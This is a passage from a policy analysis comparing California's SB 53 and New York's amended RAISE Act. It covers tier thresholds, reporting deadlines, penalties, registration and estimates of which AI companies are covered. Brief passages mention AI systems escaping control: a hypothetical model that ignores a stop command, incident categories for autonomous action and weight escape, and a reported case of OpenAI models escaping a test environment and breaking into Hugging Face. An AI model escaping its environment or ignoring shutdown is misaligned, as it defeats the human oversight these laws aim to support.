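California could have measured research spending, computing costs or capital raised instead of revenue. A third invented company, Brackwell, helps compare these measures. It is a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue. It spends $300 million a year on AI research, including $200 million to train one frontier model, and hasn't raised money from investors in decades. Ostrel spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. Varden spends $250 million a year and has raised $400 million in total.

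| Test for the upper tier | Ostrel | Varden | Brackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No |
| Computing for one training run above $100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital raised above $1 billion | Yes | No | No |

AI research spending is probably the best guide to how seriously a company is building AI. A test based on it would clearly cover Ostrel, but it would miss Brackwell, the richest of the three. Research spending is also easier to dispute than revenue. An engineer might split her day between fixing a customer chatbot and testing a new training method, and a company near the threshold could record her whole salary as a product cost. Counting all kinds of research would avoid some of these disputes, but it would also include a car maker's work on engines.

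A test based on computing costs has the opposite problem, because all three companies pass it. At today's prices, anyone who exceeds 10^26 operations has used nearly $200 million of computing, so the test adds almost nothing to the compute threshold. It would exclude companies only as prices fell, and then regardless of how rich they were. The California Report also notes that monetary costs are hard to compare across developers, but New York's original act used such a test.

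A threshold based on capital raised would most directly cover labs that have money but no sales. It is also the least complete measure, because it leaves out companies like Brackwell that pay for AI out of their profits. A lab that raised $2 billion five years ago may have spent it all, so the law would need to limit how far back it counts. It would also have to value investments made in computing credits instead of cash.

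Total assets might work better than any of these. US banking law already uses them, and the California Report mentions the $250 billion threshold above which banks face closer supervision. An asset test would count Ostrel's unspent billions and Brackwell's shops, and it would stop counting investors' money once a lab had spent it on salaries or rented computing. But assets can be hard to value, since a lab's most valuable one may be a model that its accounts record at little or nothing.

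California could use any of these measures alongside revenue. Anthropic's July 2025 examples joined revenue and spending with an "or", and California could likewise place a frontier developer in the upper tier if it had either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Ostrel, Varden and Brackwell would then all qualify. Disputes over what counts as research would still affect frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue and research budgets close to $1 billion, but few companies fit that description, and those that do would struggle to argue that they weren't well-resourced.

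## How New York adopted California's revenue line

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, a month before a California committee added a revenue test to SB 53. The New York bill classified companies by the cost of training their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the rewrite added the $500 million revenue line.

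### The test in the version signed in December 2025

The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), placed all its duties on a single tier of companies, called "large developers." A company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

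A model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million;
- its developer distilled it from a model that met both of those conditions, at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

The cost covered only the final training run, so a developer could have left out spending on experiments and failed runs. As under SB 1047, it would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training instead of what it paid.

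The $100 million total mattered only to companies that distilled, because anyone who had trained an original frontier model had, by definition, spent more than that on that model alone. Distillers could also have disputed whether the rule applied to them, because it covered only student models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's. A company whose student model scored 15% lower on standard tests might have argued that the model wasn't equivalent.

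The December text also provided that if a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer. The amended act has no such rule, so a company that buys a finished frontier model and trains none of its own appears to have no duties under it.

Large developers had heavier duties than they have now. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. This ban also covered a company's internal use of its own model. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

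Some law firms describe this version incorrectly. Cooley describes an annual independent audit and a section protecting employees, and Jones Walker also lists employee protections. The signed text contains neither. Cooley also says a large developer had to have spent more than $5 million on a single model, but that wording is from an earlier draft published by the New York State Senate.

### The deal between the governor and the legislature

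The bill did not reach Hochul until December. She opened negotiations by proposing to replace nearly all of it with the text of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, considered it too weak. For a time the talks seemed deadlocked.

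Lawmakers eventually accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Penalties were also in dispute, and Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million, according to an earlier Davis Wright Tremaine note, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's position | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
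| What makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it doesn't explain why she wanted to change how the law determined which companies it covered. The cost test specified a dollar amount, which price to use and the date of that price. It was more precise than the revenue test, which defines neither revenue nor control.

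A better explanation is that Hochul wanted New York to have the same rules as California. Companies wanted that too. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". A company that operates in both states saves effort by using one revenue figure to determine its tier in each.

Gounardes, a sponsor of the New York law, called it the strongest such law in the country, and fellow sponsor Bores said it proved that SB 53 was only a first step. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that companies had lobbied aggressively and that the law did not go substantively further than California's. Their comparison is mostly right on which companies are in the upper tier and what those companies must publish, but the sponsors have a better case on reporting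 deadlines, penalties and the regulator's powers.

City & State noted that the revenue test benefits AI developers that have raised millions or billions of dollars from investors but have little or no revenue, and companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. It is right about the investor-funded developers, but the point about China needs a qualification, because the old test covered a Chinese lab only if its model exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. DeepSeek-V3 was far too small to qualify. A Chinese lab with a model above both thresholds and $200 million in revenue would have had every duty under the old test but is in the lower tier under the new one.

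### The rewrite and the eight-day gap

Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment as two matching bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of A9449, repeals the original article and replaces it with one of the same number and name that contains California's definitions of an affiliate, a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

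The repeal came eight days after the original act was due to take effect. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and its start date was the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment, which moved the start to 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026.

The original thresholds therefore seem to have been in force for eight days. *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, dates their start to 19 March. In theory, a large developer that released a frontier model in New York on 23 March without a published safety protocol broke the law as it then stood. But it was widely known by then that the rules were about to change, and a judge would probably have little sympathy for a state that tried to enforce the old ones.

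### Four companies under both tests

The effect of the change depends on the price of computing. At the advertised H100 price in October 2026, 10^26 operations would cost about $248 million, so any developer that exceeded the compute threshold would also have exceeded the old cost threshold. If computing were cheap enough, a developer could exceed the compute threshold without exceeding the cost threshold.

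Suppose a newer chip does four times as much work per hour as an H100 and rents for an average published price of $4.50 an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $78 million. The four invented companies below all train models on this chip and have no affiliates.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of final training run | Operations | Version signed in December 2025 | Amended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
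| Fennard, a new lab | None | $150 million | 1.9 × 10^26 | Every duty | Lower tier |
| Dolverton, a conglomerate | $20 billion | $80 million | 1.02 × 10^26 | No duties | Upper tier |
| Quennick, a distiller | $900 million | $12 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties |
| Thornmoor, an established giant | $60 billion | $900 million | 1.2 × 10^27 | Every duty | Upper tier |

Fennard gains most from the amendment. Under the December text, it would have needed a safety protocol and could have faced a $10 million penalty. Now it has only the lower tier's duties, and the act sets no penalty for ignoring them. Dolverton has the full set of duties, even though Fennard's model used nearly twice as much compute as Dolverton's.

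Dolverton, by contrast, falls outside the old test because its training run cost too little, even though the model exceeded 10^26 operations. Under the new test, its $20 billion in revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations. That is accurate at October 2026 prices, when every run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. It becomes less accurate as prices fall, because a run the size of Fennard's could then cost less than $100 million and fall outside the old test.

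Quennick trains its model on the outputs of Thornmoor's model. Under the December text, Quennick's model was a frontier model because the company spent more than $5 million distilling it from another frontier model. But Quennick was not a large developer, because it had spent only $12 million of the required $100 million. It would have become one after its ninth $12 million model, when its total spending reached $108 million. If it had distilled Dolverton's $80 million model instead, none of the nine would have counted, because Dolverton's model was not a frontier model.

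Quennick probably has no duties under the amended act, no matter how many of these models it makes, because each one reaches only about 15% of the compute threshold. Its $900 million in revenue is therefore irrelevant.

Removing the distillation rule probably matters more for Thornmoor than for small distillers. Thornmoor was already a large developer, so every student model it distilled for more than $5 million would have needed a safety protocol before release. Under the amended act, a student model that Thornmoor trains with 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model and doesn't need a transparency report. Many customers might use that student model instead of the more expensive teacher.

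For its largest model, Thornmoor is in the top category either way, but its duties change. It is no longer banned from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it now has to register, pay fees and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York gives frontier developers in both tiers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

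Suppose the reactor accident at Marrick, the lab in the earlier example, happened in New York in July 2027. The reactor burst on 3 July, and an engineer discovered on 6 July that Marrick had lost control of its model. Under California's rules Marrick would probably have until 21 July to report the incident, but New York's deadline would be 9 July at the latest. If a technician had told managers on 3 July that the model ignored a stop command, they might already have had reason to believe that an incident had occurred, in which case New York's deadline would be 6 July.

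A company that reports after three days will sometimes get details wrong, so the act lets it file an amended report. The 24-hour deadline for warning of imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York kept its short deadline but gave up its broader list of incidents. The December version covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and a critical failure of a developer's controls. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

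In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident might have met that definition, because the models acted autonomously and OpenAI's controls failed. New York would still have had to show that the hack was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm and that the models had some connection to the state. The amended act uses California's definitions, so an incident like this is probably not reportable in either state. For such incidents, a broader definition would be more useful than a shorter deadline.

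The New York office can share incident reports with other public bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that California goes slightly further. Unlike New York's act, SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold and to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

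### Frameworks "in detail"

California requires an upper-tier company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Lawmakers negotiated for these changes, and City & State counted them as strengthening the law. Gluck thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference.

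The words "in detail" could matter more. A single sentence on outside evaluators would probably satisfy California's law, but New York's Attorney General could argue that it isn't detailed enough for the framework to comply. Most companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so California residents may benefit from New York's wording.

The laws also differ in how a company can change its schedule for submitting summaries of internal-use risk, which Cooley's comparison omits. In California, a company can replace the usual three-month schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. A company that wanted to report once a year might therefore be able to do so in California but not in New York.

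### Penalties for the upper tier

Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the provisions for all frontier developers, which could mislead a small lab.

The RAISE Act doesn't define a "subsequent" violation. If Marrick were in the upper tier and committed the four violations described earlier, its maximum penalty in California would be $4 million. In New York it could be $10 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three. Marrick could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has ruled on an earlier one, which would reduce the New York maximum to $4 million. Both states could also penalise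 the company for the same missing report.

The enacted section provides only monetary remedies, although Gluck's chart also lists injunctions, which the December version allowed. The Attorney General may still be able to get an injunction under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which applies to businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently. Section 63(12) applies regardless of a company's revenue, so the state could use it against a lower-tier lab that kept ignoring its duties.

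Private parties cannot sue under New York's act. A company can also argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield say the governor sought this defense, but the legislature's bill already contained it.

### Registration, ownership and fees

New York's largest addition to California's rules is a registration system for large frontier developers. These developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

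The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies than for public ones. A private company has to list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. If Thornmoor is publicly traded and its largest shareholder owns 9%, its list will be empty. A private lab must still name an investor who owned 6% and sold out three years ago. The difference makes some sense, since US securities rules already require large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves.

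Upper-tier companies also pay the costs of administering the act, in "pro rata" shares. The act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose that administration costs $6 million a year and ten companies register, with combined revenue of $1.2 trillion. Equal shares would be $600,000 each. If shares were proportional to revenue, a company with $600 million, just above the revenue line, would pay only $3,000. For that company, the difference could exceed the cost of most of the paperwork.

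After notice and a hearing, a company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year, that adds up to $365,000, or about 0.07% of the upper tier's revenue threshold. The fine alone is too small to worry a large company, but the Attorney General could also sue for up to $1 million because the company must send the statement to the state.

The daily fine provision has a drafting mistake. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the act never defines that term. The legislature clearly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way.

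The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The New York State Senate text excludes their contact people from the list but leaves open whether the office may publish their owners' names. Even a list of company names would be useful, because private companies seldom publish their accounts. If Fennard is on it, the public learns that Fennard believes its revenue, counted with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Journalists and rivals can also use the list to check whether Fennard is missing and ask why.

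### Universities and whistleblowers

The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities only for their academic research on AI. A university that trained a frontier model for research would be exempt for that work, but probably not for selling access to businesses. Many research universities have more than $500 million in revenue, so without the exemption they could be in the upper tier. The December version covered accredited universities wherever they were, but under the amended act, a Massachusetts university whose frontier model operates in New York has no exemption. Empire AI, the research computing consortium, is exempt whether or not its work is academic research.

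New York's article contains no protection for whistleblowers. Workers there can still use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects employees who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 applies to employees generally, so employees of frontier developers don't have to work on safety incidents to qualify, as they would under SB 53. But New York doesn't share California's requirement that large developers run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep employees informed about their reports.

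In September 2026 the state Attorney General's office publicised an outside channel, a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

### DIGIT and the registration portal

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the act. Under the December version, safety protocols and incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

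On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Hochul said at the same event that the state could also look into requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have to register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The year that decides a company's tier ends only the day before. A lab near the revenue line, expecting to finish the year between $490 million and $510 million, therefore has to register without knowing whether it must, or wait for its final accounts and risk a few weeks of daily fines.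 At $1,000 a day, waiting might cost less than the fees. Registering could also hurt the lab in California, where the Attorney General might cite the filing as evidence that the lab considers itself a large frontier developer.

The department doesn't appear to have issued any rule on how a company proves its tier, though it has the power to. It decides what the disclosure statement must contain, so it could ask for a revenue figure and a list of affiliates. That would help only with companies that register. To check the others, DIGIT would need a rule requiring every frontier developer to report its revenue, perhaps with a statement from its accountants. Its power to add reporting requirements for safety and transparency is probably broad enough, although a company could object that revenue has little to do with the safety of its models.

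DIGIT could also settle some questions the revenue test leaves open. A rule might require companies to use generally accepted accounting principles, set an exchange rate for foreign revenue, or adopt the SEC's definition of control. The rule would not bind California companies, but a lab that has already calculated its revenue by New York's method would have little reason to calculate it differently for California.

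### The Attorney General's AI unit

DIGIT can impose the daily fines, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to do this work. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, which was still hiring at the time of the announcement.

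The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce other laws, including rules on how chatbots respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office and develop new policy proposals. The unit will need that expertise to enforce the RAISE Act. To prove that an unregistered company belongs in the upper tier, it would have to show that the company had more than $500 million in revenue and used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations. An accountant can help with the revenue, but estimating training compute requires someone who understands how the company built its model.

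## Which companies fall in which tier

Neither statute names a company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's announcement didn't name any either when New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. Companies classify themselves, and National Law Review advises them to keep checking whether their models and revenues meet the definitions.

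On the public evidence, OpenAI and xAI are almost certainly in the upper tier. Anthropic and Google very likely are too, and Meta probably is. No company is known to be in the lower tier.

### What counts as evidence

A company's own filing is the best evidence of its tier. New York's list of registered companies will provide that evidence for large frontier developers, although a cautious company near one of the thresholds might register without having to. For now, press reports that name companies reflect journalists' conclusions. For example, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

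A framework written for SB 53 is nearly as good evidence that a company considers itself covered by the law. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI's response to an accusation by the Midas Project that it had broken SB 53 suggests that it considers itself covered too. It replied that the group had misread its framework, whereas a company that thought the law didn't apply to it would probably have said so. In August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), but this is weaker evidence because companies often lobby over laws that don't bind them.

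A safety framework that doesn't mention SB 53 is weak evidence that the company publishing it is a frontier developer. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and three of them, Cohere, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), have probably never trained a frontier model.

For training compute, the main public source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates it from what is known about a model's size, data and hardware. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates, with its own rating of how sure it is:

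| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 380% | Likely |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 350% | Likely |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33% | Likely |
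| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | Likely |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4% | Likely |

Epoch AI gives no figure for Anthropic's and Google's recent models or for Meta's Muse Spark because too little is known to make an estimate. A missing figure doesn't mean that the number is small.

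It is tempting to fill the blanks by assuming that a very capable model must have used a lot of compute. The table is a warning against that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, although it used about a fiftieth of the compute by these estimates. (It is also nine months newer, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap.)

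Revenue is easier to determine. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and the large ones discussed here are so far above $500 million that the exact figure doesn't matter. Private companies' revenue is usually given as a run rate, which can be well above the calendar-year revenue that the laws count.

### The upper tier

Revenue in 2025 sets a company's tier for 2026, and revenue in 2026 sets it for 2027. "Est." marks an estimate.

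| Company | Tier in 2026 | Compute evidence | 2025 revenue | 2026 revenue | Controlling owner | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Upper | GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26 (est.) | Over $10 billion (est.) | $40 billion run rate (est.) | OpenAI Foundation | High |
| xAI | Upper | Grok 3 and Grok 4, both above 3 × 10^26 (est.) | About $15 billion with SpaceX (est.) | Far above the line with SpaceX | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | High |
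| Anthropic | Upper | SB 53 framework; huge data centre | Over $2.5 billion by September (est.) | $33.24 billion by September | No majority owner | High |
| Google | Upper | No estimate for recent models; huge computing capacity | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | Alphabet | High |
| Meta | Probably upper | No estimate for Muse Spark; huge computing capacity | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | Mark Zuckerberg | Medium |
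| Microsoft | Upper if it has trained a frontier model | First large in-house model probably below the line | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | None | Low |
| Amazon | Upper if it has trained a frontier model | Unknown | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | None | Low |
| Nvidia | Upper if it has trained a frontier model | Nemotron-4, 1.8 × 10^25 (est.) | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | None | Low |

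Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was above the compute threshold and GPT-5 was below it. If those estimates are right, OpenAI would remain a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, even if every model it trained later was below the threshold. The estimate for GPT-4.5 would have to be almost four times too high for that model to fall below the threshold.

Whether OpenAI owes a transparency report for each later model still depends on the compute used for that model. A later version made by training GPT-5 further would cross the threshold after another 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

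Anthropic is harder to place from outside estimates alone. The table's latest figure for an Anthropic model, from February 2025, is a third of the threshold. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace Anthropic would have reached 10^26 operations before the end of 2025. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about four days at 40% utilisation. Together with the framework, this evidence leaves little doubt that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

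Anthropic also meets the revenue test. It reported $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,200% in a year, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That is 13 times its revenue for the same months of 2025, so it made about $2.6 billion in that period, more than five times the $500 million threshold. Outsiders will now find its revenue easier to check, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its tier does not depend on its valuation, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports as $1.3 trillion.

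The case for counting Google and Meta as frontier developers is based on their resources. According to Epoch AI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations costs around $200 million at rental prices, and Google and Meta each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Google has used its computing capacity to train leading models for years, and it would be very surprising if none of those models had passed the threshold.

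I would be less surprised about Meta.

Meta's Llama 4 models used relatively little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout took 4.1 × 10^24 operations, about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Muse Spark came out a year later and is much more capable, but that doesn't establish how much compute went into it, as DeepSeek's example shows.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would all be in the upper tier from the first day of a frontier training run, so only the compute test matters for them. Selling access to other companies' models doesn't count, which rules out most of what Microsoft and Amazon are known for in AI. Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview, its first large in-house model, on about 15,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than six months to reach 10^26 operations, so that model was probably below the threshold. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, which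 has 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, and the standard formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and all three companies could easily have used more compute since.

### Companies in the lower tier or outside both laws

| Company | Tier in 2026 | Compute evidence | 2025 revenue | 2026 revenue | Controlling owner | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
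| Safe Superintelligence | Lower or neither | Unknown | Little or none (est.) | Unknown | No corporate parent | Low |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Lower or neither | Unknown | Below the line (est.) | Unknown | No corporate parent | Low |
| Reflection AI | Lower or neither | Unknown | Below the line (est.) | Unknown | No corporate parent | Low |
| Mistral | Probably neither | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 (est.) | Below the line (est.) | Unknown, possibly above | No corporate parent | Medium |
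| Cohere | Probably neither | Command A, too small to reach the line | Below the line (est.) | Unknown | No corporate parent | Medium |
| DeepSeek | Neither | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 (est.) | Probably below the line | $0.5 to $1 billion run rate (est.) | Liang Wenfeng | Fairly high |
| Moonshot | Probably neither | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 (est.) | Probably below the line | $1 billion run rate (est.) | Unclear; Alibaba has been a large shareholder | Medium |
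| Z.ai | Probably neither | GLM-4.7, 4.4 × 10^24 (est.) | Under $300 million (est.) | $1.6 to $1.8 billion run rate (est.) | Listed company | Medium |
| MiniMax | Probably neither | M2, far too small to reach the line | About $100 million or less (est.) | $490 to $580 million (est.) | Listed company | Medium |
| Alibaba | Neither, but close | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10^25 (est.) | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | No majority owner | Low |
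| Cursor | Neither | Built on Kimi K2.5 | Not needed | Not needed | xAI | Fairly high |

When a company has published a model's size, one can estimate how many training tokens the model would have needed to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Cohere's Command A has 111 billion parameters, so Cohere would have needed about 150 trillion tokens, ten times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. MiniMax's M2 uses only 10 billion parameters on each token, so MiniMax would have needed more than 1,600 trillion.

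Mistral disclosed that it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 40% utilisation, those 3,000 chips would take more than two and a half years to reach the threshold.

Moonshot's status is less certain because it released a newer model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. To exceed the threshold, K3 would have needed 17 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, which came out six months earlier. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have only slightly more than doubled in that time.

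### Alibaba and the compute test

Alibaba is the company most likely to move straight from having no duties to having all of them. Its shopping and cloud businesses put its revenue far above $500 million, so its tier depends only on how much compute it uses to train a model.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took about 15% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Alibaba's training runs grew fivefold a year, like those of the leading developers, they would reach the threshold around November 2026. But Chinese developers' training runs may be growing more slowly. The training compute of DeepSeek's largest model rose from 3.3 × 10^24 operations in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10^24 in April 2026, or about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, Alibaba wouldn't reach the threshold until early 2028.

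Rhodium Group estimates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that China's AI build-out is only 15 to 20% of the size of the American one, which is a reason to expect the slower rate. But it also expects Chinese investment to double to $139 billion in 2026, so money for a single large run isn't the problem.

Outsiders can't use official chip sales to rule out such a run, either. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, and that many H100s can reach the threshold in about a month. Nothing links those chips to Alibaba, but an outside estimate can miss that much computing.

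ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would also skip the lower tier, because it has the highest AI revenue of any Chinese developer and a far larger business outside AI.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the revenue test

MiniMax's 2026 revenue will probably be so close to $500 million that the method of counting could affect which tier it falls in. In *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts MiniMax's run rate at about $100 million in December 2025, $300 million to $430 million in April and May 2026, and more than $800 million in August.

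Linear interpolation for the missing months puts MiniMax's revenue from January to August at about $270 million. The year's total would be about $540 million if the run rate then stayed at $800 million, or about $580 million if it rose steadily to management's target of $1 billion in December. But the $800 million figure is a single week's sales in August multiplied by 52. If that week was unusually good and the true run rate from August onwards was 15% lower, the year's total would be about $490 million, just under the $500 million threshold.

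The result is clearer for Z.ai because it is growing so quickly. Its annual run rate rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to Ifeng (凤凰网), in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). At the August pace of $133 million a month, Z.ai would bring in $667 million from August to December alone, even with no further growth. In 2025 it was well below the $500 million threshold. The January figure implies less than $300 million for that year, even allowing for revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, which made up most of the 2025 total and may be left out of the run rate.

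Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue run rate differ. Rhodium put it at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing* (2026), while Epoch AI put it at about $1 billion, according to Zhang (张), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Rhodium may have rounded its figure up, since it valued DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, which implies revenue of about $454 million at the reported valuation of $74 billion.

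DeepSeek's total might include more than its own sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that first funded DeepSeek. If he controls both companies, High-Flyer's fees also count, which could put DeepSeek above $500 million under the lower estimate.

None of this gives MiniMax, Z.ai or DeepSeek any duties yet, because a company has to pass the compute test first. But by the time one of them trains a frontier model, it will probably go directly into the upper tier.

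### xAI, Cursor and affiliates

xAI sold far less AI than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, and on those sales alone it might have started 2026 in the lower tier. It doesn't, for two separate reasons. xAI merged in March 2025 with X, the social network, whose advertising brings in well over $500 million a year. Musk also controls SpaceX, which he expected to earn about $15.5 billion in 2025, and two companies with the same controller are affiliates.

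SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Epoch AI now lists the lab as SpaceXAI. The timing of the purchase doesn't affect xAI's tier, since Musk already controlled both companies in 2025. The tier also doesn't depend on whether he controls Tesla, where he has a much smaller share of the votes.

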